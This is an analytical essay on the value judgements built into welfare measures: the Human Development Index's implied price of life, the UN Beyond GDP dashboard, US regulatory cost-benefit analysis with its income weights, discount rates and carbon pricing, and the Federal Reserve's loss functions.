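| Income per head | Life expectancy | Price of a year, geometric mean | Price of a year, ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 60 | $58 | $102 |
| $1,000 | 45 | $92 | $102 |
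| $50,000 | 80 | $5,180 | $5,090 |

In the HDI, an extra year of life expectancy is worth under 6 per cent of a year's income in a country with an income of $1,000 per person and a life expectancy of 60, and over 10 per cent in one with $50,000 and 80. A poor country that maximised its HDI would therefore be willing to give up a smaller share of its income for each extra year than a rich one would.

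Martin Ravallion, then head of the World Bank's research department, criticised these prices soon after the 2010 change. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he calculated that a year of life was worth $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that added 52 cents a person to yearly income in Zimbabwe and shortened the average life by a year would have raised the country's HDI. The switch to the geometric mean had lowered the price in all but eight of 169 countries. Ravallion doubted that UNDP had intended this, since its reports had promoted health for twenty years.

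The Zimbabwean figure depends heavily on the minimum income, which UNDP had set at $163. Zimbabwe's income per head was $176, so its income index was almost zero. With a minimum of $100, the same formula would have given a price more than seven times as high, though still under $4. The low income index also meant that better health could hardly raise the country's score. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, quotes another of Ravallion's calculations, that Zimbabweans would have had to live to 154 on average for their HDI to match that of the Democratic Republic of Congo, the country with the next-lowest HDI.

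### Replies from the index's defenders

Francisco Rodriguez, who led research at UNDP's Human Development Report Office, replied in *What the New Human Development Index tells us about Africa* (2010) that the critics had misread the index. He said the HDI measures capabilities, the conditions people have for leading the lives they choose, not what a society should value. In his view, the price of a year of life is high in rich countries because extra income adds so little to capabilities there. He also defended the geometric mean, arguing that a country should give health more emphasis after an HIV epidemic, but that under the ordinary average the price of a year of life would stay the same.

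The first argument explains only part of the gap. Ravallion found that the price was over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, although income was only 460 times higher. The logarithm of income accounts for a factor of 460, since under the ordinary average the price is a fixed share of income. The geometric mean accounts for the other factor of about 37. The epidemic argument is right about the direction of the change. If life expectancy in a country with an income of $1,000 falls from 60 to 45, the price rises from $58 to $92. But that is still lower than the $102 the ordinary average gives at either life expectancy.

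Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that any composite index has a ratio between its weights, and that it made little sense for Rodriguez to dismiss trade-offs while defending a new formula meant to change them. This seems right, because even if the HDI measures only capabilities, somebody has to judge that $58 and a year of life expand them equally. Ravallion preferred an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which also gives less weight to further gains in a component but adds the components instead of multiplying them. Rodriguez objected that Ravallion had given no ethical reason for dropping the special treatment of income.

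Anand instead objects that the geometric mean makes an extra year of life expectancy add more to the HDI where people are richer and better educated, which he considers incompatible with an equal claim to life. He wants UNDP to return to the ordinary average, under which an extra year adds the same amount in every country. Even then, the income that the index treats as equal in value to that year would be fifty times higher in a country with an income of $50,000 per person than in one with $1,000.

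The economist Marc Fleurbaey defends the geometric mean against Anand. In *On Human Development Indicators* (2018), he argues that anyone offered an extra year of life would rather spend it with Italy's income and schooling than with Zimbabwe's, so the year can reasonably add more to Italy's score. Saving lives in Zimbabwe can still be more urgent, because a national score measures how well off a country is, not how much priority it should get.

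Suppose a donor compares two countries of equal population by adding the logarithms of their HDIs, which gives extra weight to the country that is worse off. A year of life then adds 1 / (3(L − 20)) to the total, where L is the country's life expectancy, so it counts one and a half times as much in a country with a life expectancy of 60 as in one with 80, whatever their incomes. Fleurbaey's defence therefore works if readers apply such a rule, but UNDP publishes only the national scores. He concedes that this may confuse readers, and recommends that UNDP add an assessment of the world as a whole.

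The dispute matters more for some uses of the HDI than for others. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* compares the HDI with Chakravarty's alternatives and finds that they rank countries in much the same way. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* concludes that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs but that the HDI produces more sensible rankings. Someone who only wants to rank countries can largely ignore Ravallion's criticism, but a planning ministry that used the HDI to choose between a clinic and a factory could not, because its choice would depend directly on how much the index values an extra year of life relative to income.

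### The 31 indicators

The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP had a mandate from the Pact for the Future, a 2024 agreement in which UN member states asked for a limited number of indicators to complement GDP. The group's dashboard has four components.

| Component | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Conflict deaths, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness |
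| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1%, women's hourly pay relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Buildings and equipment, trust in other people, environmental assets |

Nearly half the indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members adopted for 2030, so many countries already collect the data. The experts preferred indicators that governments publish regularly and that cover much of the world's population. Many participants in their consultations also warned against politically sensitive or disputed measures.

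These criteria are sensible for a dashboard that nearly 200 governments are supposed to adopt, but they affect what it shows. One of the two human rights indicators covers discrimination or harassment, and the other covers violence by intimate partners. Neither covers torture or forced disappearance, which the experts thought no metric could meaningfully capture. They call for qualitative monitoring of such abuses, but a government that tortures its opponents could still report good results on the dashboard. Every country is supposed to report the pay gap between women and men, because gender inequality exists everywhere. Each government decides whether to add measures of inequality by race or caste, so those that would prefer not to report it can leave it out.

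It is not always clear whether a rise or a fall in an indicator counts as progress. One indicator, the share of time people spend on unpaid housework and care, falls if a new nursery lets a mother take a job she wants, but also if a benefit cut forces her back to work when she would rather look after her baby.

### Two candidates for a headline number

The experts wanted to publish a few headline figures alongside GDP but could not agree on any. A dashboard cannot show whether a country is better off overall when some indicators rise and others fall, and the experts recognised that much of GDP's influence comes from its being a single number. Their report describes two possibilities.

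The first is household disposable income per head, adjusted for inequality. The adjustment would raise the figure for countries more equal than a fixed reference level and lower it for less equal ones. The report does not settle on a formula, but a simple version would multiply income by (1 − G) / (1 − R), where G is the country's Gini coefficient (0 if everyone has the same income, 1 if one person has all of it) and R is the reference level. With R at 0.36, a country with an income of $20,000 and a Gini of 0.30 would score $21,875, while one with an income of $22,000 and a Gini of 0.45 would score $18,906.

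The choice of inequality measure also matters. The experts list several options, including the Gini coefficient, the Atkinson index and the income share of the richest 1 per cent. If statisticians used the richest 1 per cent's share, a transfer from a comfortable family to a destitute one would not change the headline number, as long as neither family was in the top 1 per cent.

The second possibility starts from this adjusted income and reduces it further when a country falls short of a benchmark, such as the median, in health, environmental quality or other areas. If people with a life expectancy five years below the benchmark would give up 20 per cent of their income to close the gap, a country with that shortfall and an adjusted income of $10,000 would score $8,000. Researchers have already estimated this trade-off for life expectancy, but not for several of the other areas. The benchmark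 is another value choice. Since the adjustment only penalises shortfalls, a country already above the health benchmark would not raise its score by improving health further.

### Where the weights can come from

The report divides weighting methods into normative ones and data-driven ones, which derive weights from statistical patterns. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the combination of indicators that captures as much of the variation between countries as possible. If income, schooling and clean water tend to rise together while loneliness varies independently, loneliness will get little weight, no matter how unhappy it makes people. Correlations between indicators don't show how much any of them matters. The High-Level Expert Group warns that data-driven weights still involve value judgements, but leave them implicit.

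Equal weights, as in the HDI, are the simplest normative method. *On dashboards and indicators* (Fleurbaey, 2026) traces them to the principle that weights should be equal unless there is a reason to make them unequal. But equal weights alone do not determine how much a year of life counts relative to a year of school, because this also depends on how each indicator is scaled. Under the ordinary average, raising the minimum of the life expectancy scale from 20 to 40 years would increase the implied value of a year of life from 10 to 15 per cent of income, although each component would still have a weight of one third.

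Experts, officials or members of the public can also set weights by deliberation. This makes the judgement explicit and may give it more legitimacy, but the result depends on who takes part and how the organisers phrase the questions.

Preference-based methods take the weights from people's own valuations. Researchers can ask what people would give up for better health, observe what they do give up, or estimate how health and income affect reported life satisfaction. If a year of healthy life raises satisfaction as much as an 8 per cent rise in income does, the index would treat the two as equally valuable. Such estimates are hard to make, and a survey of satisfaction can show only an association. Fleurbaey nevertheless favours them for weighing goods within one person's life, where people may reasonably differ. He argues that inequality aversion calls for ethical deliberation because it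 concerns conflicts between people. Someone would therefore still have to choose that parameter in a preference-based index.

### Whether a dashboard avoids the choice

A dashboard without a headline number has no explicit weights, which is part of its appeal to governments that disagree about values. Fleurbaey argues that whoever uses the dashboard then does the weighing. If an official's decisions are consistent, they reflect a ranking of the goods on the dashboard that could be written as an objective function.

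Suppose a health minister funds a screening programme that costs $300 for each year of life it adds, and rejects a road safety scheme that would cost $150 per year added. If nothing else distinguishes the two, no price for a year of life can justify both decisions, and moving the money to road safety would add more years at no extra cost. An explicit price would have exposed the mistake. With a dashboard, the minister can cite healthy life expectancy to defend funding the screening and public finances to defend rejecting the road safety scheme.

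The number of indicators makes this kind of selective reading easy. If each of 31 indicators were equally likely to improve or worsen, independently of the rest, the chance of all of them moving in the same direction would be about one in a billion. Real indicators are related, so the true chance is higher, but a government will nearly always be able to cite some that improved, and its opponents some that worsened.

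There are still good reasons to keep the indicators separate. A government can see from a falling index that something has gone wrong, but it needs the components to find out what. In an index, a large enough gain in one area can also offset a loss in another, and some losses arguably should not be offset. The High-Level Expert Group gives the example of a country that looks sustainable because its gains in factories and skills outweigh the destruction of its natural environment. Reporting environmental limits separately lets a government treat them as constraints. Somebody must then set each limit, but that may be easier than agreeing on a price for a forest.

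A dashboard also leaves the weighing of indicators to politicians, whom voters can remove, rather than to statisticians. This is a reasonable defence if the politicians state their priorities, but if they don't, voters see the budget without knowing how the politicians weighed the indicators to reach it.

Fleurbaey, who advised the experts on headline indicators, thinks that statisticians should publish both an index and a dashboard. He thinks they should start with the index and derive the dashboard from its components, because a list drawn up without a theory gives no guidance on how to combine its items. Because people disagree about justice, he proposes a separate index for each of four schools of thought. A utilitarian index could be average life satisfaction. An egalitarian one would focus on those with the worst living conditions, and a meritocratic one would compare the opportunities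 of people from different backgrounds. A libertarian index could measure the share of market income that people keep after taxes and benefits, so a rich person who pays a large share in tax would count as worse off than a poor person who pays little.

This proposal makes the disagreement visible and would let citizens check whether a policy looks good by their own standards. However, somebody has to decide which schools are reasonable enough to include, and a government could publicise whichever of the four indices was rising. GDP might then keep its position because it is one number. Participants in the UN consultations raised the same concern about complicated frameworks.

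### Negotiations at the UN

Member states began discussing the experts' report in May 2026, in talks led by Spain and Guyana. In September, the United Nations (2026) circulated a paper setting out the main elements of an agreement, after receiving more than 160 submissions for it. Governments were moving towards a limited set of comparable indicators that each country could adapt, but they still disagreed about whether to have a single index, a few headline numbers, or none. The talks resumed on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia, with a roadmap leading to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

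Mexico has already matched 21 of the UN dashboard's 31 indicators to its own statistics, and Britain already tracks 59 indicators of well-being.

The September paper also suggests that the new measures could eventually inform decisions about development finance. The World Bank's IDA uses an income cutoff in deciding which countries qualify for cheap loans. A lender using a dashboard would instead have to combine the indicators or set a threshold for each, and either method would require the value judgements that the experts left open. Their report suggests that a UN scientific committee might continue the work on headline numbers. In *Towards A New Compass of Progress*, an article for the United Nations University, Tsuyuki-Tomlinson (2026) considers such numbers critical for the new measures to rival GDP, and warns that the negotiations may take years.

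## Cost-benefit analysis of US regulation

Before a US federal agency issues a major regulation, it normally estimates the rule's effects in dollars and subtracts the costs from the benefits to get the net benefit. Regulators choose and publish a price for longer life, whereas the HDI only implies one. President Reagan made cost-benefit analysis a general requirement in 1981, when he ordered agencies to regulate only if benefits outweighed costs. President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993, which remains in force, requires only that benefits justify costs.

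The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, reviews the agencies' calculations and issues instructions for them in Circular A-4. OMB rewrote the 2003 version in November 2023 under President Biden, and the Trump administration rescinded the new version in January 2025, as Robinson recounts in *Guidance Is Not Enough*.

### How an agency computes net benefit

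Suppose the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is considering a rule that would require filters on industrial boilers. Its analysts forecast emissions without the rule, which gives them a baseline, and then with it. They estimate how much less soot people would breathe and use medical studies to convert this into fewer deaths, heart attacks and asthma attacks. They put a price on each of these, add up the benefits B and costs C for each year t, and discount later years at a rate r:

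net benefit = Σ (B_t − C_t) / (1 + r)^t

Suppose the filters cost $600 million now and prevent five deaths a year for 20 years, starting next year. If analysts value each prevented death at $10 million, the benefits are $50 million a year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, these benefits are worth $744 million today, which is $144 million more than the cost, so the rule passes. At 7 per cent they are worth $530 million, which is $70 million less than the cost, so the rule fails. The 2003 circular asked agencies to report results at both rates.

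Prevented deaths account for most of the benefits of federal regulation. Viscusi (2024), in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function*, cites estimates that 80 per cent of the benefits of all federal regulations come from EPA rules. Half of the total comes from limits on fine particles, which are small enough to get deep into the lungs. A change in how the EPA values a death from these particles can therefore affect the total more than almost any other change in the calculation.

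An agency that wants to issue a rule also has a reason to make its estimated net benefits positive. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, gives examples in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*. In a study of hazardous waste sites, he and a colleague found that the EPA often assumed without good evidence that land use would change, and that these assumptions affected the estimated benefits. An analysis of fuel economy standards assumed that car buyers completely ignore fuel savings.

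### Whether a dollar counts more for the poor

Under the 2003 circular, agencies counted a dollar the same whoever gained or lost it, as the Kaldor–Hicks test does. The 2023 version allowed them to multiply each income group's gains and losses by a weight:

weight = (group's median income / US median income)^(−1.4)

This is the welfare weight from Atkinson's formula with an inequality aversion of 1.4. It is scaled so that a dollar to someone with the median income counts as one dollar. A dollar to someone with half the median income counts as 2^1.4 dollars, or about $2.60. OMB's *Circular A-94* (2023), the companion guidance for federal spending, contains the same formula. Agencies could use the weighted total as their main estimate or as a supplement.

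Suppose a rule brings $5 million of benefits to households with half the median income and imposes $10 million of costs on households with twice the median. Without income weights, the rule fails by $5 million. With them, the benefits count as $13.2 million and the costs as $3.8 million, so it passes by $9.4 million. If instead the poorer group paid the $5 million and the richer group received the $10 million, the rule would pass by $5 million without weights and fail by $9.4 million with them.

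Viscusi objects that the weights make regulation a wasteful way to help the poor. He calculates the weights for a median income of $75,000 and applies them to houses each worth one year of the owner's income.

| Household income and house price | Weight | Weighted value of the house |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 4.66 | $116,400 |
| $50,000 | 1.76 | $88,200 |
| $75,000 | 1.00 | $75,000 |
| $200,000 | 0.25 | $50,600 |
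| $1,000,000 | 0.03 | $27,000 |

With these weights, the government could justify spending $116,400 to save a house that would sell for $25,000. Viscusi points out that the government could instead pay the owner $70,700. The owner would then be $45,700 better off than if the house were saved, and whoever bears the cost would save the same amount. He concludes that cost-benefit analysis should measure efficiency, meaning the largest total gain in dollars, with effects on different income groups reported separately.

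Many economists would leave redistribution to taxes and benefits. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell gave the best-known argument for this in 1994. An income tax can reach everyone who is poor, while a regulation reaches only the people it happens to affect. Redistributing by either route weakens the incentive to earn, but doing it through regulation also means choosing a less efficient rule.

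Like the Kaldor–Hicks test, these arguments depend on a payment that may never be made. The EPA can order a factory to install filters, but only Congress could give people living nearby money instead.

The table also shows a result that Viscusi calls somewhat paradoxical, which is that the million-dollar house counts for less than a quarter as much as the $25,000 one. This happens because the elasticity of 1.4 is greater than 1, so doubling the owner's income cuts the weight by more than half. With an elasticity of exactly 1, every house in the table would count as $75,000, and with a lower one the more expensive houses would count for more. The choice of elasticity therefore determines whether the government gives priority to protecting expensive houses or cheaper ones.

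In its reply to public comments, OMB (2023) based the figure of 1.4 on four kinds of evidence: how strongly people avoid financial risk, how happy they report being at different incomes, how they spread spending over time, and how their willingness to pay for safety rises with income. The British government uses 1.3, and a literature review by Daniel Acland and David Greenberg first recommended 1.5 and later estimated 1.6. Moving from 1.3 to 1.6 raises the weight at half the median income from 2.5 to 3.0, a fairly small change compared with moving from zero, where the weight is 1, to any of these figures.

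An analyst who leaves out the weights implicitly uses an elasticity of zero, a point that was central to OMB's defence. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) likewise argues that weights count everyone's welfare equally, because a dollar of willingness to pay represents more welfare when it comes from a poor person.

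OMB called the estimation of welfare a descriptive exercise, which seems too strong. Evidence about risk shows how much an extra dollar matters to one person at different incomes. To compare different people, OMB also had to assume that they are similar on average. That is a sensible default, but Robbins, who found the same assumption convenient in 1932, refused to call it scientific. His objection is no reason to prefer the unweighted total, though, when an agency uses that total to decide who bears a loss.

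OMB had asked nine experts to review the draft. Blomquist (2025), in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, reports that all but one wanted the unweighted figure as the main estimate. Blomquist was one of those eight, but his quotations from the other reviewers largely support his account. Kenneth Gillingham of Yale strongly supported weights, but only as a supplement, because few researchers had yet put them into practice. Joseph Cordes of George Washington University wanted agencies, like tax analysts, to show who gains and who loses and leave the weighing to politicians. The exception, Christina Romer of Berkeley, didn't say which estimate should be the main one. She asked agencies to publish costs and benefits by income group before applying any weights.

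Romer's request is perhaps the most useful, because anyone who has that breakdown can apply an elasticity of 0, 1.4 or 3 and see whether the rule still passes. But producing the breakdown takes a lot of work. To find out who ultimately pays for a boiler filter, an agency has to estimate how much of the cost reaches customers through prices and workers through wages.

### How much the future counts

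Economists often derive a discount rate from a rule that the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out in 1928:

r = d + hg

The first term, d, is the rate at which a gain loses value merely because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g. The elasticity h describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If g is 1.5 per cent a year, h is 1.4 and d is 0.5 per cent, then r is 2.6 per cent. Most of that rate reflects the expectation that people in the future will be richer and will need an extra dollar less, rather than impatience.

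Acland and Greenberg note in *Elasticity of marginal utility of income for distributional weighting and social discounting* that the elasticity in this rule also determines the income weights. A higher value makes a dollar count for more when it goes to a poor person today, but for less when it goes to a future generation that is likely to be richer. Someone who cares strongly about inequality should therefore discount the future more heavily, unless they expect later generations to be poorer than us, whether because of climate change or something else.

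The most famous dispute about these terms followed a 2006 review of climate economics that Nicholas Stern led for the British government. Stern called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus of Yale, who built the DICE model, preferred to start with smaller cuts and deepen them over time. He attributed most of the difference to the discount rate.

| | d | h | g | r | Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years |
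|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2.0% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

Stern saw no ethical reason to give people less weight because they are born later, and set d at 0.1 per cent only to allow for the chance of human extinction. Nordhaus thought the discount rate should match the returns people get on their investments. If capital earns 5.5 per cent and a cut in emissions returns only 1.4 per cent, we could leave our descendants better off by investing the money elsewhere. He also calculated that Stern's figures would justify giving up more than half of one year's world consumption now to prevent an annual loss of 0.1 per cent of consumption starting two centuries later.

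This last result is hard to accept and is probably the best argument against a discount rate as low as Stern's. The investment argument is weaker because it requires somebody to set the money aside and a century of governments to leave it alone. Market returns also reflect choices that living people make about their own lives, and people who are not yet born have no say in them. Neither economist's h fits his reputation. If Nordhaus used his value of 2 to compare people alive today, which DICE does not do, a dollar would count four times as much for someone with half the income. With Stern's value, it would count only twice as much.

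OMB has mostly taken its discount rates from markets. In 2003 it based the 3 per cent rate on returns to government bonds and the 7 per cent rate on returns to private investment. The 2023 draft replaced both with a single default of 1.7 per cent, also based on bonds. The reviewers thought this figure was too precise, and nearly all who commented on its level thought it too low, partly because central banks had held interest rates down for years. Several suggested 2 per cent, and Blomquist sees a near consensus around 3 per cent. OMB chose 2 per cent for the final version.

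A benefit of $1 million in 50 years is worth about $372,000 today at 2 per cent, $228,000 at 3 per cent and $34,000 at 7 per cent. When the Trump administration rescinded the 2023 circular, it reinstated the 2003 version, which uses the two higher rates. The change hardly affects a rule whose benefits arrive within a year or two, but it can determine whether regulators adopt one that prevents cancers decades later.

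### The social cost of carbon

The discount rate matters most for greenhouse gases, because a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today warms the planet for centuries. The social cost of carbon is the present value of all the damage from one extra tonne. In 2023 the EPA put it at $120 for a tonne emitted in 2020 at a discount rate of 2.5 per cent, $190 at 2 per cent and $340 at 1.5 per cent. A regulation that cuts emissions at a cost of $150 a tonne would therefore fail a cost-benefit test at 2.5 per cent and pass at the other two rates.

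The figure also depends on whether damage outside the United States counts. Under the 2003 circular, agencies were to focus on benefits and costs to US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately (Hay and Xie 2023). The first Trump administration counted only domestic damage, used discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent, and arrived at roughly $1 to $7 a tonne. The Biden administration counted damage worldwide. OMB argued that if the United States takes account of harm to other countries, they may cut their own emissions, which would benefit Americans too. Critics replied that those countries might benefit from the American cuts and do nothing themselves. Viscusi wanted agencies to publish both figures but base the main analysis on benefits to the United States, because many statutes call for that.

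Even the global estimate did not count everyone equally. Viscusi points out that in its 2022 analysis the EPA valued American deaths at the American rate and adjusted the value of deaths elsewhere for income. A death from heat in Niger therefore counted for much less than one in Arizona. This matters a great deal because deaths may account for as much as three-quarters of the estimated global damage.

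The United States no longer has an official social cost of carbon for regulation. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group that had produced the government's estimates and withdrew them as unscientific, politicised and without basis in legislation. In May OMB told agencies to leave such estimates out of their analyses unless a law plainly required them. GBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, reports that the EPA then declined to put a value on greenhouse gas cuts in its proposals to weaken vehicle standards and to withdraw the endangerment finding, its 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health. The EPA withdrew the finding in February 2026.

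The administration has a point about uncertainty, since lowering the discount rate by half a percentage point can nearly double the estimate. But if an agency adds up a rule's effects without a figure for carbon, it counts each tonne as zero in the total, which is lower than any of these estimates, including the domestic one.

### One price for every life

Analysts value preventing deaths by estimating how much people will pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. They estimate it mostly from the extra wages workers receive for dangerous jobs, and from surveys. American agencies generally use figures somewhat above $10 million.

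Richer people will pay more for safety, so the same method would give a lower value for poorer people. Agencies nevertheless use one average for everybody. Viscusi and Thomas Kniesner estimated that, if the value rises in proportion to income, this average is 1.9 times the value for a worker at the 10th percentile of income and 1.3 times the value for the median Hispanic worker. Agencies that never adopted income weights have thus for years given poorer people extra weight in the largest category of benefits.

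Whether using the same value for everyone helps the poor depends on who pays. Suppose a boiler rule lowers everyone's risk of death by 1 in 100,000, which the EPA values at $100 a person. A worker at the 10th percentile of income would pay only about $53 for it. If the factory's shareholders bear the cost, the worker gets the safety for free. But if the factory raises prices to recover a cost of $80 a person, the rule still passes the cost-benefit test, and the worker pays more for the safety than it is worth to them.

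The usual defence of a single figure for the value of a life is that a government should value its citizens' lives equally. With separate figures, the EPA would calculate a larger benefit from putting filters near rich neighbourhoods first. This is a strong moral reason, but it does not follow from willingness to pay or from the 2023 income weights. If an agency let the value of a life rise in proportion to income and then applied the weights, saving someone on $25,000 would count about three times as much as saving someone on $400,000. OMB warned agencies to be cautious about applying income weights to population averages, which may already account for income. Viscusi replied that the two adjustments cancel exactly only if the value of a life rises with income at the same rate as the weights fall, which the evidence does not support.

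With a single figure, preventing a death at 80 also counts as much as preventing one at 8, whereas health services that count life-years give more weight to saving the child. The EPA tried an alternative estimate that valued people over 70 at 37 per cent less, but abandoned it in 2003 after protests from older Americans.

### Counting costs without benefits

Executive Order 14192, with which President Trump ended the 2023 circular, also requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they issue a new one. The savings from the repeals must exceed the new rule's costs. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, argue that these requirements effectively make agencies compare costs with cost savings instead of with benefits. An agency could meet the savings requirement by repealing a rule that costs companies $12 million a year, even if that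 rule prevents $200 million of harm.

There is a case for limiting the total cost of regulation. Even if every rule passes its own cost-benefit test, the combined burden may become unmanageable for a small firm, and an agency that doesn't pay for its rules has little reason to set priorities. But the limit could work as a constraint, with agencies still choosing the rules that do the most good within it. Making low cost the objective instead favours repealing expensive rules, however much good they do.

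Two later steps reduced the analysis further. An order of February 2025 told agencies to identify and repeal rules that exceed their legal authority, without the usual cost-benefit analysis. In October a senior OMB official, Jeffrey Clark, dropped the requirement to analyse such repeals and set a presumptive limit of 14 days for OMB's review of rules that are unlawful on their face. The net benefit of an unlawful rule is arguably irrelevant, but the agencies themselves decide which rules are unlawful.

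### The EPA stops pricing the benefits of cleaner air

On 15 January 2026, the EPA published new emission limits for the gas turbines that many power plants use. The agency also announced that it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone while it considered other techniques (Arnold & Porter, *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking*, 2026). It would still estimate the tonnes of pollution avoided and the costs to industry.

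Hirji's *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits in setting air pollution rules* reports that the agency gave uncertainty as its reason. The EPA said that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision" and that the effects of pollution have become less certain as emissions have fallen. Each step of the calculation does involve error, from the air quality models to the medical evidence and the value assigned to a life. A spokesperson said that the EPA would still consider health effects.

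Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under President Biden, told Hirji that the agency could express its uncertainty by publishing a range, as it has done before. A range would be useful because uncertainty affects a decision only when the range includes the cost. If the benefits of a $600 million rule lie somewhere between $400 million and $1.1 billion, the EPA has reason to hesitate, but if they lie between $2 billion and $9 billion, it can be confident that the rule passes while still being very unsure of the figure. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings from key air pollution rules* (2026) reports that the Biden administration had estimated that its stricter limit on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths by 2032 and bring as much as $77 of health benefits for each dollar spent. Even a tenth of that return would be well above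 the cost.

The EPA also applied its doubts only to the benefits. Estimates of industry's costs are uncertain too, but the agency still publishes them in dollars. Richard Revesz, who headed the OMB office that wrote the 2023 circular, told GBH that benefits are easier to ignore when only the costs are given in dollars. Fraas and colleagues agree, though Viscusi had opposed Revesz's circular. They report that the turbine analysis includes small costs and savings for business but no estimate of the deaths or hospital stays that might result from the weaker rule. In their view, the EPA has abandoned cost-benefit analysis for the rules whose benefits most clearly exceed their costs.

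The decision has less legal force than this suggests, because the Clean Air Act sets many standards without such a calculation. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets national limits for common pollutants, which must protect public health with a margin of safety. When the EPA lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre in 2024, it could not legally base the new limit on the estimate of $77 per dollar. The Trump administration asked a court to strike down the limit, but the court upheld it in June 2026, according to *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks* (Jones, 2026).

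The EPA must consider costs when it regulates turbines and other specific sources of pollution, but the Act does not prescribe a formula. The agency has long described the health effects of some hazardous pollutants without putting a dollar value on those effects. Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, told GBH that courts have never required agencies to weigh costs and benefits in a particular way, but that a sophisticated cost-benefit analysis is impossible unless the agency tries to price both.

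Fraas and colleagues suggest that Congress have one of its own agencies estimate benefits, such as the Congressional Budget Office, which has no rule of its own to defend. Meanwhile, outside researchers are producing estimates. In November 2026, nine months after the EPA withdrew its endangerment finding, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that repealing federal standards for cars and power plants would cause about $780 billion in harm from extra air pollution.

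## Inflation and unemployment in central bank decisions

A central bank tries to keep inflation and unemployment stable and close to chosen levels, whereas cost-benefit analysts look for the rule with the largest net benefit. The bank's main tool is a short-term interest rate. When it raises the rate, borrowing becomes more expensive, households and firms spend less, and inflation tends to fall, but some people lose their jobs. The bank must therefore judge how much unemployment a given fall in inflation is worth.

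The US Congress has told the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Congress didn't specify how to weigh these goals and left that to the Federal Open Market Committee, the group of Federal Reserve officials that sets the interest rate. Since 2012 the Committee has aimed for 2 per cent inflation.

### The loss function

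Economists usually write the objective as a loss function, an objective function that the bank tries to make as small as possible:

L = (π − 2)² + k(u − u*)²

Here π is inflation, u is the unemployment rate, and u* is the natural rate, roughly the lowest unemployment the economy can sustain without inflation rising. The weight k determines how much an unemployment gap counts relative to an inflation gap of the same size.

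Suppose the inflation target is 2 per cent and the natural rate of unemployment is 4 per cent. The loss is the squared inflation gap plus k times the squared unemployment gap, where k is the weight placed on unemployment. On path A, inflation is 4 per cent and unemployment is 5 per cent, so the gaps are 2 and 1 and the loss is 4 + k. On path B, inflation is 3 per cent and unemployment is 6.5 per cent, so the gaps are 1 and 2.5 and the loss is 1 + 6.25k. Path A has the lower loss if k is above about 0.57, and path B does if k is below that.

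Squaring the gaps makes large ones count disproportionately. One year with a gap of 2 points counts as much as four years with a gap of 1. If the formula used the plain size of each gap, the threshold would be 0.67, so someone with a k of 0.6 would switch from A to B. Squaring also makes a gap count equally in either direction, so unemployment of 3 per cent is as bad as 5 per cent.

Squaring the unemployment gap gives little weight to the first job losses. A rise in unemployment from 4 to 4.5 per cent adds 0.25k to the loss, while a rise from 4.5 to 5 per cent adds 0.75k, though the same number of people lose work each time. This is partly justified, because finding a new job is harder when many others are looking. But economists also square the gaps because it makes the best policy much easier to calculate.

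The Fed was in this position in late 2026. According to Gulf News' *Inflation bites*, inflation was 3.8 per cent in October and unemployment later fell to 4.0 per cent, which most policymakers consider close to maximum employment. With almost no unemployment gap, nearly all the loss comes from inflation, whatever the value of k. The Committee had raised its rate in September for the first time in three years. In October its chairman, Warsh, called conditions on the employment side "quite positive" and said the discussion had focused mainly on prices (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026).

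### The weights Fed staff use

Fed economists regularly show the Committee the results of optimal-control exercises. They take a forecast and a computer model of the economy, then search for the path of interest rates that minimises the total loss over many years. Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider (2014), in *Optimal-Control Monetary Policy in the FRB/US Model*, give the formula:

total loss = Σ 0.99^t [a(π_t − 2)² + b(u_t − u*)² + c(i_t − i_{t−1})²]

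The sum runs over quarters, and i is the interest rate. The last term mainly prevents unrealistic jumps in the rate. In the baseline, all three weights equal 1. A loss ten years away counts two-thirds as much as one today, but removing the discounting hardly changes the results, because the model economy settles within 20 years.

As in the HDI, the effect of equal weights depends on the units. By a common rule of thumb, a 1-point gap in unemployment goes with a gap of about 2 per cent in output. If the formula used output instead of unemployment, output would need a weight of only 0.25 to produce the same policy.

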